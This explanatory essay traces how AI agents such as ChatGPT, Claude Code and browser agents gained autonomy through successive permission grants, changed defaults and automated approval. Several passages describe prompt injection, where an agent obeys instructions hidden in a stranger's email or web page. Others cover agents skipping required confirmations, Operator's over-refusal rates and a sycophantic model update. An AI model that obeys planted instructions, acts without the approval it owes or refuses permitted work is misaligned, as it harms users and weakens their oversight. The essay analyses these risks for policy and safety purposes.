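# How AI systems gain autonomy step by step, without an explicit decision

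## What it means to give an AI system more autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, clicking on web pages or sending messages. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or checking it. Agents, and the software that steers cars, can gain autonomy when a company releases a feature or changes a setting, when a user tells the software to stop asking for permission, or when a carmaker sends new code to vehicles it has already sold. Somebody makes each of these changes on purpose, but it is much less clear that anybody decides on the cumulative delegation, meaning the total authority a system holds after many separate grants.

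In autumn 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. On 22 October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had settled into a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the force driving society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this view because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree that it is good.

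A month later, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills's sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The article also quotes past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one from February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". People who hold this view give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people have little reason to keep driving once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

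Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to say he wanted to surrender human free will. His reply relied on a distinction that Castro (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei rejects letting AI govern society, but he sees large gains in letting an AI system complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or writing software. He thinks deployment of such systems should slow or stop in some cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei complained that rivals used such phrases without much changing what their companies were building. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "deliberate choices" and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to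 people.

In the same weeks, companies were changing what their existing agents could do without asking for approval. On the day of Ball's lecture, Anthropic announced in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would soon replace the user's approval of each action in new sessions of most Claude apps. It had made the same change in its coding agent, Claude Code, in August. Four days later, GitHub (2026) made a similar check generally available as an option in its programming assistant, Copilot. Amodei's distinction does not help much with changes like these, because an agent that answers mail, moves appointments and edits files is only doing tasks and governs nobody, yet someone has given it authority over a good part of a person's affairs.

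### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what a system is able to do. An action permission is authority to take a given kind of action on given accounts, files, sites or roads. Autonomy is different from both, and product announcements show how each can change without the others. In September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which was better than its predecessor at coding and operating a computer. This increased capability without users granting anything. In October, ChatGPT users gained the option of connecting their iCloud mail and calendar, which gave ChatGPT new permission to search their mail and change their calendar. ChatGPT Wallet, listed under 13 November in OpenAI's *Notes de la versió* (2026), the Catalan edition of its release notes, lets an agent pay for things. This is a substantial new permission but adds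 hardly any autonomy, because the user must still review the merchant, items and total, and authorize each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Anthropic's October change gave Claude more autonomy without permitting any new kind of action, because a person no longer had to approve each of the actions it could already take.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) build a five-level scale on this separation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's remaining role. To show how the levels differ, they give the same agent, with the same model and tools, the same request at every level, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

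At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and opens the web pages, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take back any piece of work at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work, and stops to ask which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over the work. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as an analysis tool that requires an access key, or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity log during the work and gets a complete report at the end, but whose only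 control is an emergency off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale by Feng and colleagues to sort the agents that organisations build for themselves. However, the same role name can mean different things on different scales. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for a user who advises while the agent leads. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces another scale, in which the consultant is an AI system that takes a substantive role only when a human invokes it. Such a system would be near the bottom of the scale by Feng and colleagues.

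Because the model, the tools and the request stay the same throughout their example, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from capability. A strong agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Morris and colleagues, whose 2023 levels the survey also covers, expect autonomy to rise as capabilities advance. The two positions are compatible if capability makes autonomy more tempting but doesn't determine how much an agent gets. The example shows that a developer can choose a level of autonomy, but not that any developer did. An agent's autonomy in use may also differ from the level it was designed to have. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", in which a user who has stopped paying attention approves whatever appears. That user is still nominally an approver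 but acts almost as an observer, which can happen without any developer choosing it.

### Six ways authority grows

Authority can grow while the underlying model stays exactly the same. An assistant that handles someone's email can gain it in six ways:

1. A new kind of action: the assistant could only draft replies, and now it may send them.
2. Wider reach: it worked in one office inbox, and now it also works in the owner's personal account.
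3. Fewer approvals: the owner clicks "don't ask again", and replies to colleagues go out unseen.
4. A changed default: the vendor makes sending without asking the initial setting, and the owner never opens the settings page.
5. A machine reviewer in place of a person: a second model reads each outgoing message and releases those it considers safe.
6. Longer or self-started runs: the assistant used to work while the owner watched, and now it wakes whenever a message arrives.

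A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. Clicking "don't ask again" saves an allow rule, a setting that lets the agent take a class of actions without a prompt. An allow rule is usually also a standing grant, a permission that stays in force after the task it was given for. A default is the setting that applies to people who don't choose one. In automated approval, another model, rather than a person, reviews the agent's proposed actions.

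One announcement can combine several of these six changes. Anthropic's October change added a machine reviewer, made it the default and removed most prompts. GitHub's change added a machine reviewer for developers who select it.

The list leaves out upgrades to a better model because they grant no new authority. But an upgrade changes what the system can do with the authority it already has. If an owner gives a clumsy model permission to send mail, its more capable successor keeps that permission without anyone renewing it. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) argues that when an agent changes in a way that bears on its authorization, it should not keep its authority merely because its identity is the same. Someone must be able to point to evidence about the changed system.

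### Testing for an authorization point

An authorization point is a moment at which an identifiable person or body decides whether a system may have more autonomy, and could refuse. Five questions help to find out whether a given change passed through one:

1. Who decided?
2. Did they decide on more autonomy itself, or on something else that brought it along?
3. What evidence came first?
4. Did anyone record the decision where those affected could see it?
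5. Could those affected refuse it or reverse it?

The second is the easiest to overlook. Someone who connects a calendar to find a free hour on Thursday has made a decision only about Thursday, but the connection may last for years.

Anthropic's October change does fairly well on the first three. The company decided on autonomy as such, and it tested automated approval before making it the default. However, the data it published concern Claude Code, while the change extends to apps that people use for other work. The change was recorded unevenly. Anthropic announced it at the top of an article from August and promised administrators of large organisations an email before the default changed for them. For Claude Science, another of its apps, Anthropic (2026) noted the switch in a changelog, below an item about security certificates and near several lines on bug fixes. Users of that app can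 turn the feature off for new sessions in the settings, but those who never read changelogs may not know they have that choice. The change therefore had an authorization point inside the company.

For GitHub, the answers are almost the opposite. A developer must pick "assisted" from a menu that also offers manual approval, so the person affected makes the decision, and it is plainly a decision about autonomy. An employer can disable the option or make it the starting mode for everyone, in which case a developer who doesn't want it must opt out. GitHub's notice included no test results, so a developer who relies on the notice alone chooses without evidence.

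### How reasonable steps add up

Even if every step in a series passes these tests, nobody may have considered the total increase in autonomy. The simplest reason is that people compare each step with the situation just before it. An owner who already lets the assistant reply to colleagues sees little difference in letting it reply to clients. Few people compare the result with the assistant they first installed, which could only write drafts.

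Grants also interact. Six grants require six decisions but form fifteen pairs, and the risk often comes from two grants combined. For example, permission to read mail from strangers and permission to forward documents without asking are each modest, but an assistant with both may obey an instruction hidden in a stranger's message and forward the owner's files. The owner could have approved each grant after careful thought without ever considering the combination. Often no single person approves all the grants, since the vendor sets the default, an employer sets the policy and the user saves the allow rules.

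Safeguards can also accumulate without a plan, and users may then turn them all off at once. Giri and Raina (2026) describe this happening with Amazon's coding agent in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*. Asked to fix a failing test, Kiro would pause for approval before running the tests, before editing the file and before rerunning the tests. Each prompt "made sense on its own", they write, but the interruptions added up over a long task, and many users turned on a setting that lets every tool run without approval. In a one-week sample of interactive command-line sessions, 13.4% began with that setting on. Those users chose the setting, but they may have been thinking more about interruptions than about what an unsupervised agent should be free to do.

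At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, Altman described something similar happening to a whole society. He spoke of people coming to rely on AI systems they cannot really understand, and of society veering off in a strange direction as a result, "without a drop of malevolence from anyone" (The Washington Times, 2025). This is conjecture, and the example of one person's inbox doesn't prove it, but the mechanism is the same in both.

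There is a serious case, however, that small, reversible steps are the prudent way to extend trust, as employers do with new staff. Much of the evidence about how an agent handles authority comes from giving it some, so a single decision at the outset would rest on less knowledge and do more damage if it were wrong. Shajari formalizes this idea by treating authority as a reversible state that expands or contracts with the evidence. For example, a trading agent may have permission to trade alone on the assumption that markets are reasonably calm. When a severe disruption breaks that assumption, the agent is limited to smaller positions, to trades that a human approves, or to recommendations, even though the agent itself has not changed. It can regain its authority when new evidence supports it. Shajari has tested this only in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. OpenAI's November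 proposal is also stepwise, though it concerns capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want safeguards in place before each increase.

This defence is sound within limits, but it depends on more than the steps being small. In Shajari's design, the person in charge sets a ceiling in advance that the agent cannot exceed, however good the evidence, so someone has considered how much autonomy it could gain in total. (Feng and colleagues propose a similar role for third parties, who would issue "autonomy certificates" stating an agent's maximum level.) The design also reduces the agent's authority when the evidence for it lapses, whereas an ordinary allow rule stays until someone deletes it. Autonomy can also become harder to reverse with use. A user can switch an assistant back to manual approval in a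 few seconds, but a firm that has since reassigned the people who used to check the work will need much longer to restore those checks.

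## How ChatGPT gained permission to act, release by release

In the earliest entry of its public release notes for ChatGPT, dated 15 December 2022, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would refuse fewer questions, that users would soon be able to see their past conversations, and that it was testing a daily message cap. ChatGPT could only answer questions then, but by November 2026 it could edit a user's files, send email and text messages, start work when someone else's message arrived, and pay for a hotel room once the user had approved the purchase.

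The notes are a good but incomplete record of how this happened. They have no entry for the launch of Operator, ChatGPT agent or Atlas, three products that could act on web pages, though they have one for Atlas's retirement. OpenAI also edits the notes after publishing them. The version of 10 September 2026 included an item from the day before announcing that deep research was now part of two other products. By the end of October, OpenAI had removed the item. Business customers have separate notes, and some changes appear only there.

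### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model produces only text. That text can contain instructions, but another process has to carry them out, as OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced ChatGPT's first connections to outside services. Each plugin came with a short file describing a service and how to call it. The model saw that description along with the conversation and could write a request to, say, Expedia or Instacart.

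Three months later OpenAI offered developers a more reliable version, known as function calling. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gives the example request "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday". The developer has already told the model that a function called send_email exists and that it needs a recipient and a message. OpenAI had trained the model to detect when a request needs a function, so it writes a JSON object, which is text in a format that programs can read, instead of a conversational reply. The object contains the recipient and message. The developer's own code then runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which carries on from there (Willison, 2023).

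An email is sent only when ordinary software acts on the model's text, so that software determines what the model is permitted to do. A developer can add or remove a confirmation step between the text and the action without changing the model. OpenAI advised developers to have users confirm any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email or buying something, because text returned by a tool could instruct the model to take actions the user didn't want. Someone had already demonstrated this attack, which is called prompt injection.

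OpenAI deliberately limited what ChatGPT's plugins could do in 2023. The browser could retrieve pages but couldn't submit forms, and ChatGPT's code ran in a sealed environment without internet access. Testers OpenAI had asked to attack the system found that plugins without safeguards could send spam and fraudulent email. OpenAI first gave access to people on a waitlist. Seven weeks later, it began extending browsing and plugins to all Plus subscribers, who had to switch them on in a beta panel.

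In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build and share. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs*, builders could add "custom actions" that connected a GPT to a database, an inbox or a shop. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, ChatGPT must ask the user every time before taking an action labelled consequential. For other actions, the user also sees an "always allow" button, which gives standing permission. Requests that only fetch data are labelled inconsequential by default and all others consequential, but the builder, who may be a stranger to the user, can change the label and so control whether the button appears. When confirmations for some GPTs hung, OpenAI suggested on its status page that users set the affected GPTs to "Always allow" to get them working again, which meant giving standing permission to work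 around a bug.

### Fifteen additions to ChatGPT's authority

The table lists fifteen release-note entries in which ChatGPT gained more authority to act. Each row shows the main one of the six ways in which authority grows, though several entries combine more than one. The last column labels an announcement "autonomy" if it described ChatGPT deciding or doing more by itself, and "convenience" if it mainly described a saving of effort. The final row comes from OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, and the others come from the main ChatGPT notes.

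| Date | What ChatGPT could newly do | How authority grew | Announced as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Mar 2023 | Browse, run code and call outside services through plugins | New kind of action | Autonomy |
| 6 Nov 2023 | Use whatever services a GPT's builder connects | Wider reach | Convenience |
| 14 Jan 2025 | Run tasks at a set time | Self-started runs | Autonomy |
| 12 Aug 2025 | Consult connected Gmail, calendar and contacts without the user selecting them each time | Fewer approvals | Convenience |
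| 25 Sep 2025 | Research overnight and deliver a daily briefing (Pulse) | Self-started runs | Autonomy |
| 27 Mar 2026 | Write to Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox, where supported | New kind of action | Convenience |
| 8 Apr 2026 | Send mail from shared Outlook mailboxes, and change or delete events in shared calendars | New kind of action | Convenience |
| 8 Jun 2026 | Send email from the user's connected Gmail or Outlook account | Wider reach | Convenience |
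| 9 Jul 2026 | Carry out long tasks across apps and files (ChatGPT Work) | Longer runs | Autonomy |
| 13 Aug 2026 | Edit files in Google Drive from its file library | Wider reach | Convenience |
| 20 Aug 2026 | Read and send Apple Messages | Wider reach | Convenience |
| 25 Aug 2026 | Start work when an email or Slack message arrives | Self-started runs | Autonomy |
| 14 Sep 2026 | Use newly connected health data without asking each time | Changed default | Autonomy |
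| 29 Sep 2026 | Pursue a goal between conversations (dots) | Longer, self-started runs | Autonomy |
| 13 Nov 2026 | Pay for purchases that the user approves (Wallet) | New kind of action | Convenience |

Two of the fifteen date from 2023, none from 2024, three from 2025 and ten from 2026. Five fall within the 47 days from 13 August to 29 September 2026. None of them transferred approvals from the user to a second model.

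### From reading to writing

For most of 2025, ChatGPT's connections to other apps were for finding information. A user could connect a mailbox or a folder of documents, and ChatGPT would search it and quote from it. The March 2026 update added the ability to write to connected apps. People who already used the four apps had to reconnect them to get the new version. Reconnecting served as authorization, because a connection made for reading did not gain write access unless the user acted.

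Businesses got a similar change in June. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu* (2026) announced that ChatGPT could search Slack and, if an administrator allowed it, also join channels, set reminders, upload files and edit the user's profile.

The approval rules changed in the same month. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026) describes three settings for connected apps: always ask, ask before any change, and ask before important actions. Under the third, which is the default, ChatGPT reads from apps without asking but asks before actions that might have significant effects outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Individual users received a similar choice ten days later. The default is looser than the 2023 rule for custom actions, which required confirmation each time for anything beyond fetching data unless the builder had relabelled the action. It depends on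 a judgment about which changes are important, and smaller changes can go through without a prompt.

ChatGPT Work, introduced on 9 July, is an agent for longer jobs that may end in a finished report or website. For large organisations, the web and mobile versions were off during a two-week preview, then came on automatically unless an administrator had opted out. Staff could therefore get access to the agent without an administrator deciding to allow it.

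The Google Drive change of 13 August is easy to miss because nearly all of the announcement is about browsing Drive files inside ChatGPT and adding them to a chat without uploading them again. The permission for ChatGPT to alter the original file, if the user has authorized it, appears in one sentence at the end of a paragraph.

A week later the ChatGPT app for Mac gained access to Apple Messages. It can search a person's text conversations and write and send new messages. It asks the user to approve the wording and recipients "by default", which suggests that the user can change this. OpenAI listed the feature among small updates, just after an item about changing a website's address. Only the user can refuse the connection, and the friends and relatives whose messages ChatGPT can then search may never learn of it.

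### When an incoming message starts the work

On 25 August OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers create tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, a Slack channel receives a message, or a pull request (a proposed change to code) changes on GitHub. These tasks rely on webhooks, which are automatic notices that one service sends to another when something happens. For example, a user might instruct ChatGPT once to draft next steps whenever a client comments in a particular channel. A client's comment can then start a run, in which ChatGPT reads the comment, follows the instruction, and pauses if it reaches an action that requires approval.

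ChatGPT had been running scheduled tasks in the user's absence since January 2025. Someone who schedules a briefing for Monday at eight knows when it will run and roughly what it will read. But with an event trigger, anyone whose message fits the user's instruction can start a run, and ChatGPT begins by reading that message.

This is close to the danger OpenAI described to developers in 2023, when it advised them to take information only from trusted tools and to make users confirm actions with real-world effects. An inbox that strangers can write to is not a trusted source, so confirmation is the main safeguard left. It helps prevent a harmful message from being sent, but it offers less protection earlier in the run. If ChatGPT may read other connected apps without asking, a hostile email could influence what it looks up and what it puts in a draft. Whether such an attack succeeds depends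 on how well the model resists hidden instructions, and the August announcement contains no figures on that.

Approving an action is also harder in these circumstances. Someone who finds a request waiting after lunch must first work out what came in and how ChatGPT interpreted it, whereas someone who asked for an email a minute ago already knows what it should contain. The person coming back from lunch is probably also more inclined to approve the request.

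On the same day, OpenAI made scheduled tasks shareable. The recipient gets an independent copy, connects their own accounts and can edit the instructions, but may well run a standing instruction that somebody else wrote. In workplaces, an agent that someone has mentioned once in a Slack thread can answer later messages there without another mention, unless its creator restricts it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026).

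At the end of September, OpenAI extended event triggers from the three named services to any supported plugin that can report a change. It also introduced dots, always-on agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working towards a goal between conversations. The user connects the apps and decides what the dot may do by itself. A month later, dots could also text their users first.

### Limits that OpenAI added along the way

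Some releases came with limits on ChatGPT's authority. Computer History, announced on the same day as Drive editing, logs a person's activity in chosen Mac apps and websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it. It is off by default, and in businesses an administrator must grant access before an employee can turn it on. When OpenAI launched its personal finance feature in May 2026, it told users what ChatGPT could not do with a connected bank account: move money, pay bills, place trades or file taxes.

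Lockdown Mode, which became available to every logged-in user in June, disables live browsing, agent mode and other features that an attacker might use to extract data. OpenAI also puts a warning label on some settings. OpenAI's *Elevated risk labels* says the label marks features whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. Both measures leave the decision to the user, so they mostly help people who already know about the risks.

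GPT-6 Astra, released to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, came with monitoring to detect when an agent may have misread its instructions. Unlike automated approval, this monitoring returns decisions to a person. It can pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it.

A few permissions lapse. When OpenAI tightened how phones pair with the computers they control through Codex, its coding agent, connections that had been idle since before 8 June had to be paired again. OpenAI is also replacing GPTs with a new generation of plugins, and its *Configuring actions in GPTs* warns that custom actions do not carry over automatically, so someone has to set up and test a replacement. The extra work is a nuisance for builders, but it makes them reconsider a permission they may have forgotten.

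### Which entries announced autonomy

Seven of the fifteen announcements in the table openly presented the change as greater autonomy, and the other eight presented it as a convenience. All five announcements about longer or self-started runs were open about the added autonomy. Among the eight announcements that added a new kind of action or extended ChatGPT's reach, only the one for the original plugins was open about it.

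The most likely explanation is commercial, and OpenAI may not have been hiding anything. An agent that works while its owner sleeps is a selling point, so OpenAI advertises the autonomy. Permission to send an email only saves the user from switching windows, and OpenAI described it that way. The 8 June entry lists it alongside interactive charts, a table of contents for long chats and a fix to autocorrection. These descriptions are all accurate, but a reader looking for when ChatGPT became able to write to people in the user's name would have to find it in a list of interface improvements.

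When OpenAI presented GPTs at its first developer day, Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents* observed that the company was approaching important questions about how much agency AI systems should have. OpenAI agreed that GPTs were a step towards agents that take on real tasks. It argues generally for taking such steps one at a time.

### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. In the plugins announcement, it wrote that a gradual rollout would let it study real-world use, impact and safety problems. When it introduced GPTs, it added that moving "incrementally" towards agents leaves time for technical work and for society to adapt. This is the general case for small, reversible steps, and it holds only if the company uses what it finds in one release to shape the next.

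Some evidence suggests that OpenAI can correct problems after release without having to foresee them. In July 2023 it switched off browsing after learning that ChatGPT could reproduce the full text of a web page on request, which it had not intended. It restored browsing twelve weeks later. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too eager to agree with people.

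Analytics India Magazine's *ChatGPT Plugins, Next Big Disaster in the Making* objected early to the plugins launch, arguing that a phased rollout still ends in general availability, so the phases affect only how abruptly people get there. That argument goes too far if the company is willing to stop, but the pause in browsing is the only case in the notes where OpenAI took back a permission to act because of something learned from its use. The sycophancy problem concerned how the model talked, and Pulse and Atlas both ended because OpenAI was moving their functions into other parts of ChatGPT.

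OpenAI can learn about autonomy from gradual release only if someone measures the right things between steps. Before letting incoming mail start a run, OpenAI would benefit from knowing how often people regretted or reversed what ChatGPT had done with its existing permissions, and whether the actions they approved turned out better than those it took without asking. The company would also need to know whether people reject bad actions when asked for approval, which it could test by proposing some plainly wrong actions to volunteers and counting how many they stop. Because permissions interact, tests of prompt injection would have to use accounts with the mix of connections people really have. OpenAI would also have to decide in advance which result would delay the next release.

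Learning also takes time. Five days separated the Apple Messages release from the first event triggers. OpenAI may have tested both privately for months, but public use of one is unlikely to have informed the other. On 29 September, OpenAI announced sixteen items, including dots and the wider event triggers, which makes it hard to attribute any later problem to one of them. A basic measure of society's adaptation would be whether users can list what they have allowed ChatGPT to do and know how to revoke it.

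Only one entry in the table includes a measurement as a reason for asking users less often. On 14 September, less than eight weeks after opening its health feature to users across the United States, OpenAI changed the default for new connections. Unless users had chosen a stricter general setting, ChatGPT could now use their medical records and fitness data when relevant without asking each time. It would still ask before doing something sensitive, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this setting. That is good evidence of what most early users preferred, but weaker evidence about later users, who may be less comfortable with the feature. Up to 30% of early users had not made that choice. The figure also doesn't show whether the majority had chosen well, which would require knowing how often ChatGPT used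 their records in ways they would have refused if it had asked.

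## Browser agents and the actions they must ask about

A browser agent uses websites the way a person does, through the buttons and text boxes on the page, so it can work on sites that have no connection to ChatGPT or any other assistant, such as a plumber's booking form or a government office's website. OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, in January 2025 as a preview for a limited group of users. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model looks at a screenshot of the page and picks an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field. The browser carries out the action, the model gets a new screenshot, and this repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs the user.

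OpenAI first trained the model on examples so that it could read a screen and click in the right place. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach the model to reason and recover from errors. Operator works from pictures of the screen, which caused some odd failures. When it had to copy a long string of random characters, it almost always read the string off the screen instead of using copy and paste, and it often got a character wrong.

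Approval is also harder to enforce for clicks than for function calls, where every action has a name. On a web page, sending an email, deleting a folder and buying a sofa are all clicks. Ordinary software can detect which site the agent is on but usually not what a click will do, so the model has to identify consequential clicks and request approval before making them. Some websites now offer agents named tools, which OpenAI began to support in ChatGPT's desktop browser on 31 August 2026, but on other sites approval still depends on the model's judgment.

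### What Operator left to its user

To decide what Operator could do alone, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm a mistake could cause and how easily someone could undo it. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before finalising any action that had effects outside the conversation, such as making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. When a site required a password, Operator handed the browser to the user to type it in. On email and certain other sites, it ran in "watch mode", which paused the work whenever the user became inactive or left the page. It was also trained to refuse some tasks, including bank transactions and stock trades. In a test on synthetic examples, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was meant to refuse.

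Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI tested the model on 100 prompts resembling everyday requests and found 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. In the other five, the model sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, put the wrong date on a medication reminder, and twice removed labels from emails in bulk. OpenAI estimated that asking the user to confirm actions cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

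### Six unasked cases in a hundred

OpenAI tested the confirmations on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. It measured recall, the share of cases requiring a confirmation in which the model asked for one. The first version of Operator averaged 92%. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the underlying model with one based on its o3 reasoning model and ran the test again (OpenAI, 2025). The new version reached 94% and asked every time before a financial transaction.

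The agent asked in 94% of the cases where the rules required it to, and went ahead without asking in about 6%. The user would often have said yes, so these cases were not necessarily accidents. For a rough estimate of the danger, suppose that the agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of tasks, as the unprotected model did, and independently fails to ask in 6%. About three tasks in a thousand would then end in a serious mistake that nobody had a chance to stop, or about one a month for someone who gave the agent ten tasks a day.

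That estimate mixes results from two models, and it is probably too low for the newer one if that model made mistakes as often. The two failures also aren't independent, because a model that mistakes a "Send" button for "Save draft" takes the wrong action and skips the question for the same reason. The estimate also assumes that people catch every mistake they are asked about. The o3 version asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test, so all its misses involved other kinds of action. These can be harder to undo than a mistaken order, which a shop may refund. For example, an email can't be taken back once its recipient has read it.

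The May update also made Operator refuse fewer acceptable requests. In OpenAI's test for harmful requests, the earlier model wrongly refused 30% of the acceptable ones, and the o3 version refused 13%. People could therefore hand over some tasks that the earlier model had turned down, although OpenAI had not changed the list of forbidden tasks.

Confirmations also help defend against prompt injection. OpenAI found the first model susceptible in 23% of its tests and the second in 20%, without counting the effect of a separate monitor that pauses the agent when the screen looks suspicious. But as with event triggers, a confirmation comes too late to limit what a hijacked agent reads, which depends largely on the accounts it is signed in to.

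### How agents got past the login page

In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. People could import their saved passwords into it, but according to the release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent could not use them or fill in forms from stored data. It also could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions.

The ban on saved passwords gave users limited protection. Operator worked in its own browser, but the Atlas agent worked in the user's, where the user might already be signed in to a mailbox, a shop and a bank. The agent could act on those sites without a password unless the user chose a logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) acknowledged this risk and said that the agent would pause on financial and other sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching. In February 2026 OpenAI made the agent more persistent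 at tedious jobs, such as extracting tasks from hundreds of emails, a change the release notes described as reducing its "laziness".

Google went further in January 2026, when it launched auto browse, a feature of the Gemini assistant in its Chrome browser. Tabriz announced in *The new era of browsing* that auto browse could sign in to websites through Google Password Manager if the user allowed it. The password manager does not share the password with Gemini. Google's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, explains that Chrome lists sites with this permission under "Gemini can sign in for you". The permission for each site lasts until the user removes the site from the list.

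Google was stricter in other ways. The user reviews a plan before the agent starts. Gemini is meant to ask before it sends messages, submits forms, schedules events or opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. It is also meant to hand over to the user to pay, accept terms of service or create an account. The rule about sensitive sites is a useful addition because it applies before the agent has read anything. But Google says on its help page only that Gemini "aims to ask", and lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make.

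OpenAI retired Atlas on 9 August 2026. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI told users that the replacement browser in the ChatGPT desktop app would support account logins and downloads where available. It presented these as browser improvements, although it had listed the inability to download files as a safeguard when it launched Atlas.

ChatGPT Work also has a cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers instead of the user's. Its rules were at first tighter than Operator's. In July, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser could not sign in or pay, and the task stopped if a site required either. On 25 August OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro subscribers sign in to some websites and "step away" while the agent continued.

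MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the login procedure. A second model checks the login request for signs of phishing, and the agent pauses while the user enters a password in a form that the main model cannot see. The user can then close the app or switch off the computer, and the session may stay open for later tasks. Notebookcheck points out that the cookie that keeps the session open is enough to enter the account without the password or a second security step. Hiding the password from the model therefore keeps the password from leaking, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do once logged in.

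*ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that ChatGPT Work could act in tabs the user already had open in Chrome. On 2 December, OpenAI let its dots sign in with saved logins. According to *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026), the user approves a login once and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. Just over a year earlier, OpenAI had blocked its agent from accessing saved passwords.

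### Booking one appointment under two sets of rules

Suppose a US driver has to book an appointment at the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the state office that issues driving licences, and the website requires an account.

In January 2025, the driver describes the task to Operator, which opens the site and stops at the login page. The driver takes over, types the password and returns control. Operator checks the available dates and fills in the form. If it has to open the driver's webmail to find a reference number, watch mode applies and the driver must stay on the page. Operator should ask for confirmation before the final click, because a booking has an effect outside the conversation.

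In August 2026 OpenAI gave booking a DMV appointment as one example of what ChatGPT Work could now do. The agent shows the driver a login form, and the driver signs in, perhaps enters a security code, and can then put the phone away. The agent searches for a date and asks the driver to confirm before it completes the reservation. If a week later the driver needs to change the appointment, the session may still be open, in which case the agent can go straight to the booking page.

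For the first booking, the driver signs in and confirms under both sets of rules. The main difference is that in 2026 OpenAI expected the driver to be away between those steps. Nobody is then watching if the agent opens the wrong record or follows an instruction planted on a page, and the driver sees only the final request. On the second booking, the driver may not have to sign in, which saves effort but removes a step that showed the driver which account the agent was about to enter.

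The table compares the rules for each product.

| Product | Signing in | Must the user watch? | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | User types the password | Yes, on email and certain other sites | Asks before a purchase; refuses bank transactions |
| Atlas, October 2025 | No saved passwords, but can use sites where the user is signed in | Yes, on financial and other sensitive sites | Trained to ask before "many important actions" |
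| Chrome auto browse, January 2026 | Saved passwords, if the user permits | Google advises it | User completes the payment |
| ChatGPT Work cloud browser, July 2026 | Not possible | Not to sign in or pay, since the task stops | Not possible |
| ChatGPT Work cloud browser, 25 August 2026 | User signs in; session may stay open | No | Asks before completing a payment |
| Dots, 2 December 2026 | Saved login, after one approval | No | Designed to ask before a payment; user makes money transfers |

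The rules on logins and attendance have loosened since Operator, though the cloud browser started with stricter rules. The rule on payments has hardly changed. OpenAI's newest agents are still supposed to ask before they pay, and Google wants the user to complete the transaction. The rule on bank transfers has changed slightly, since Operator refused to make them and a dot leaves that step to the user.

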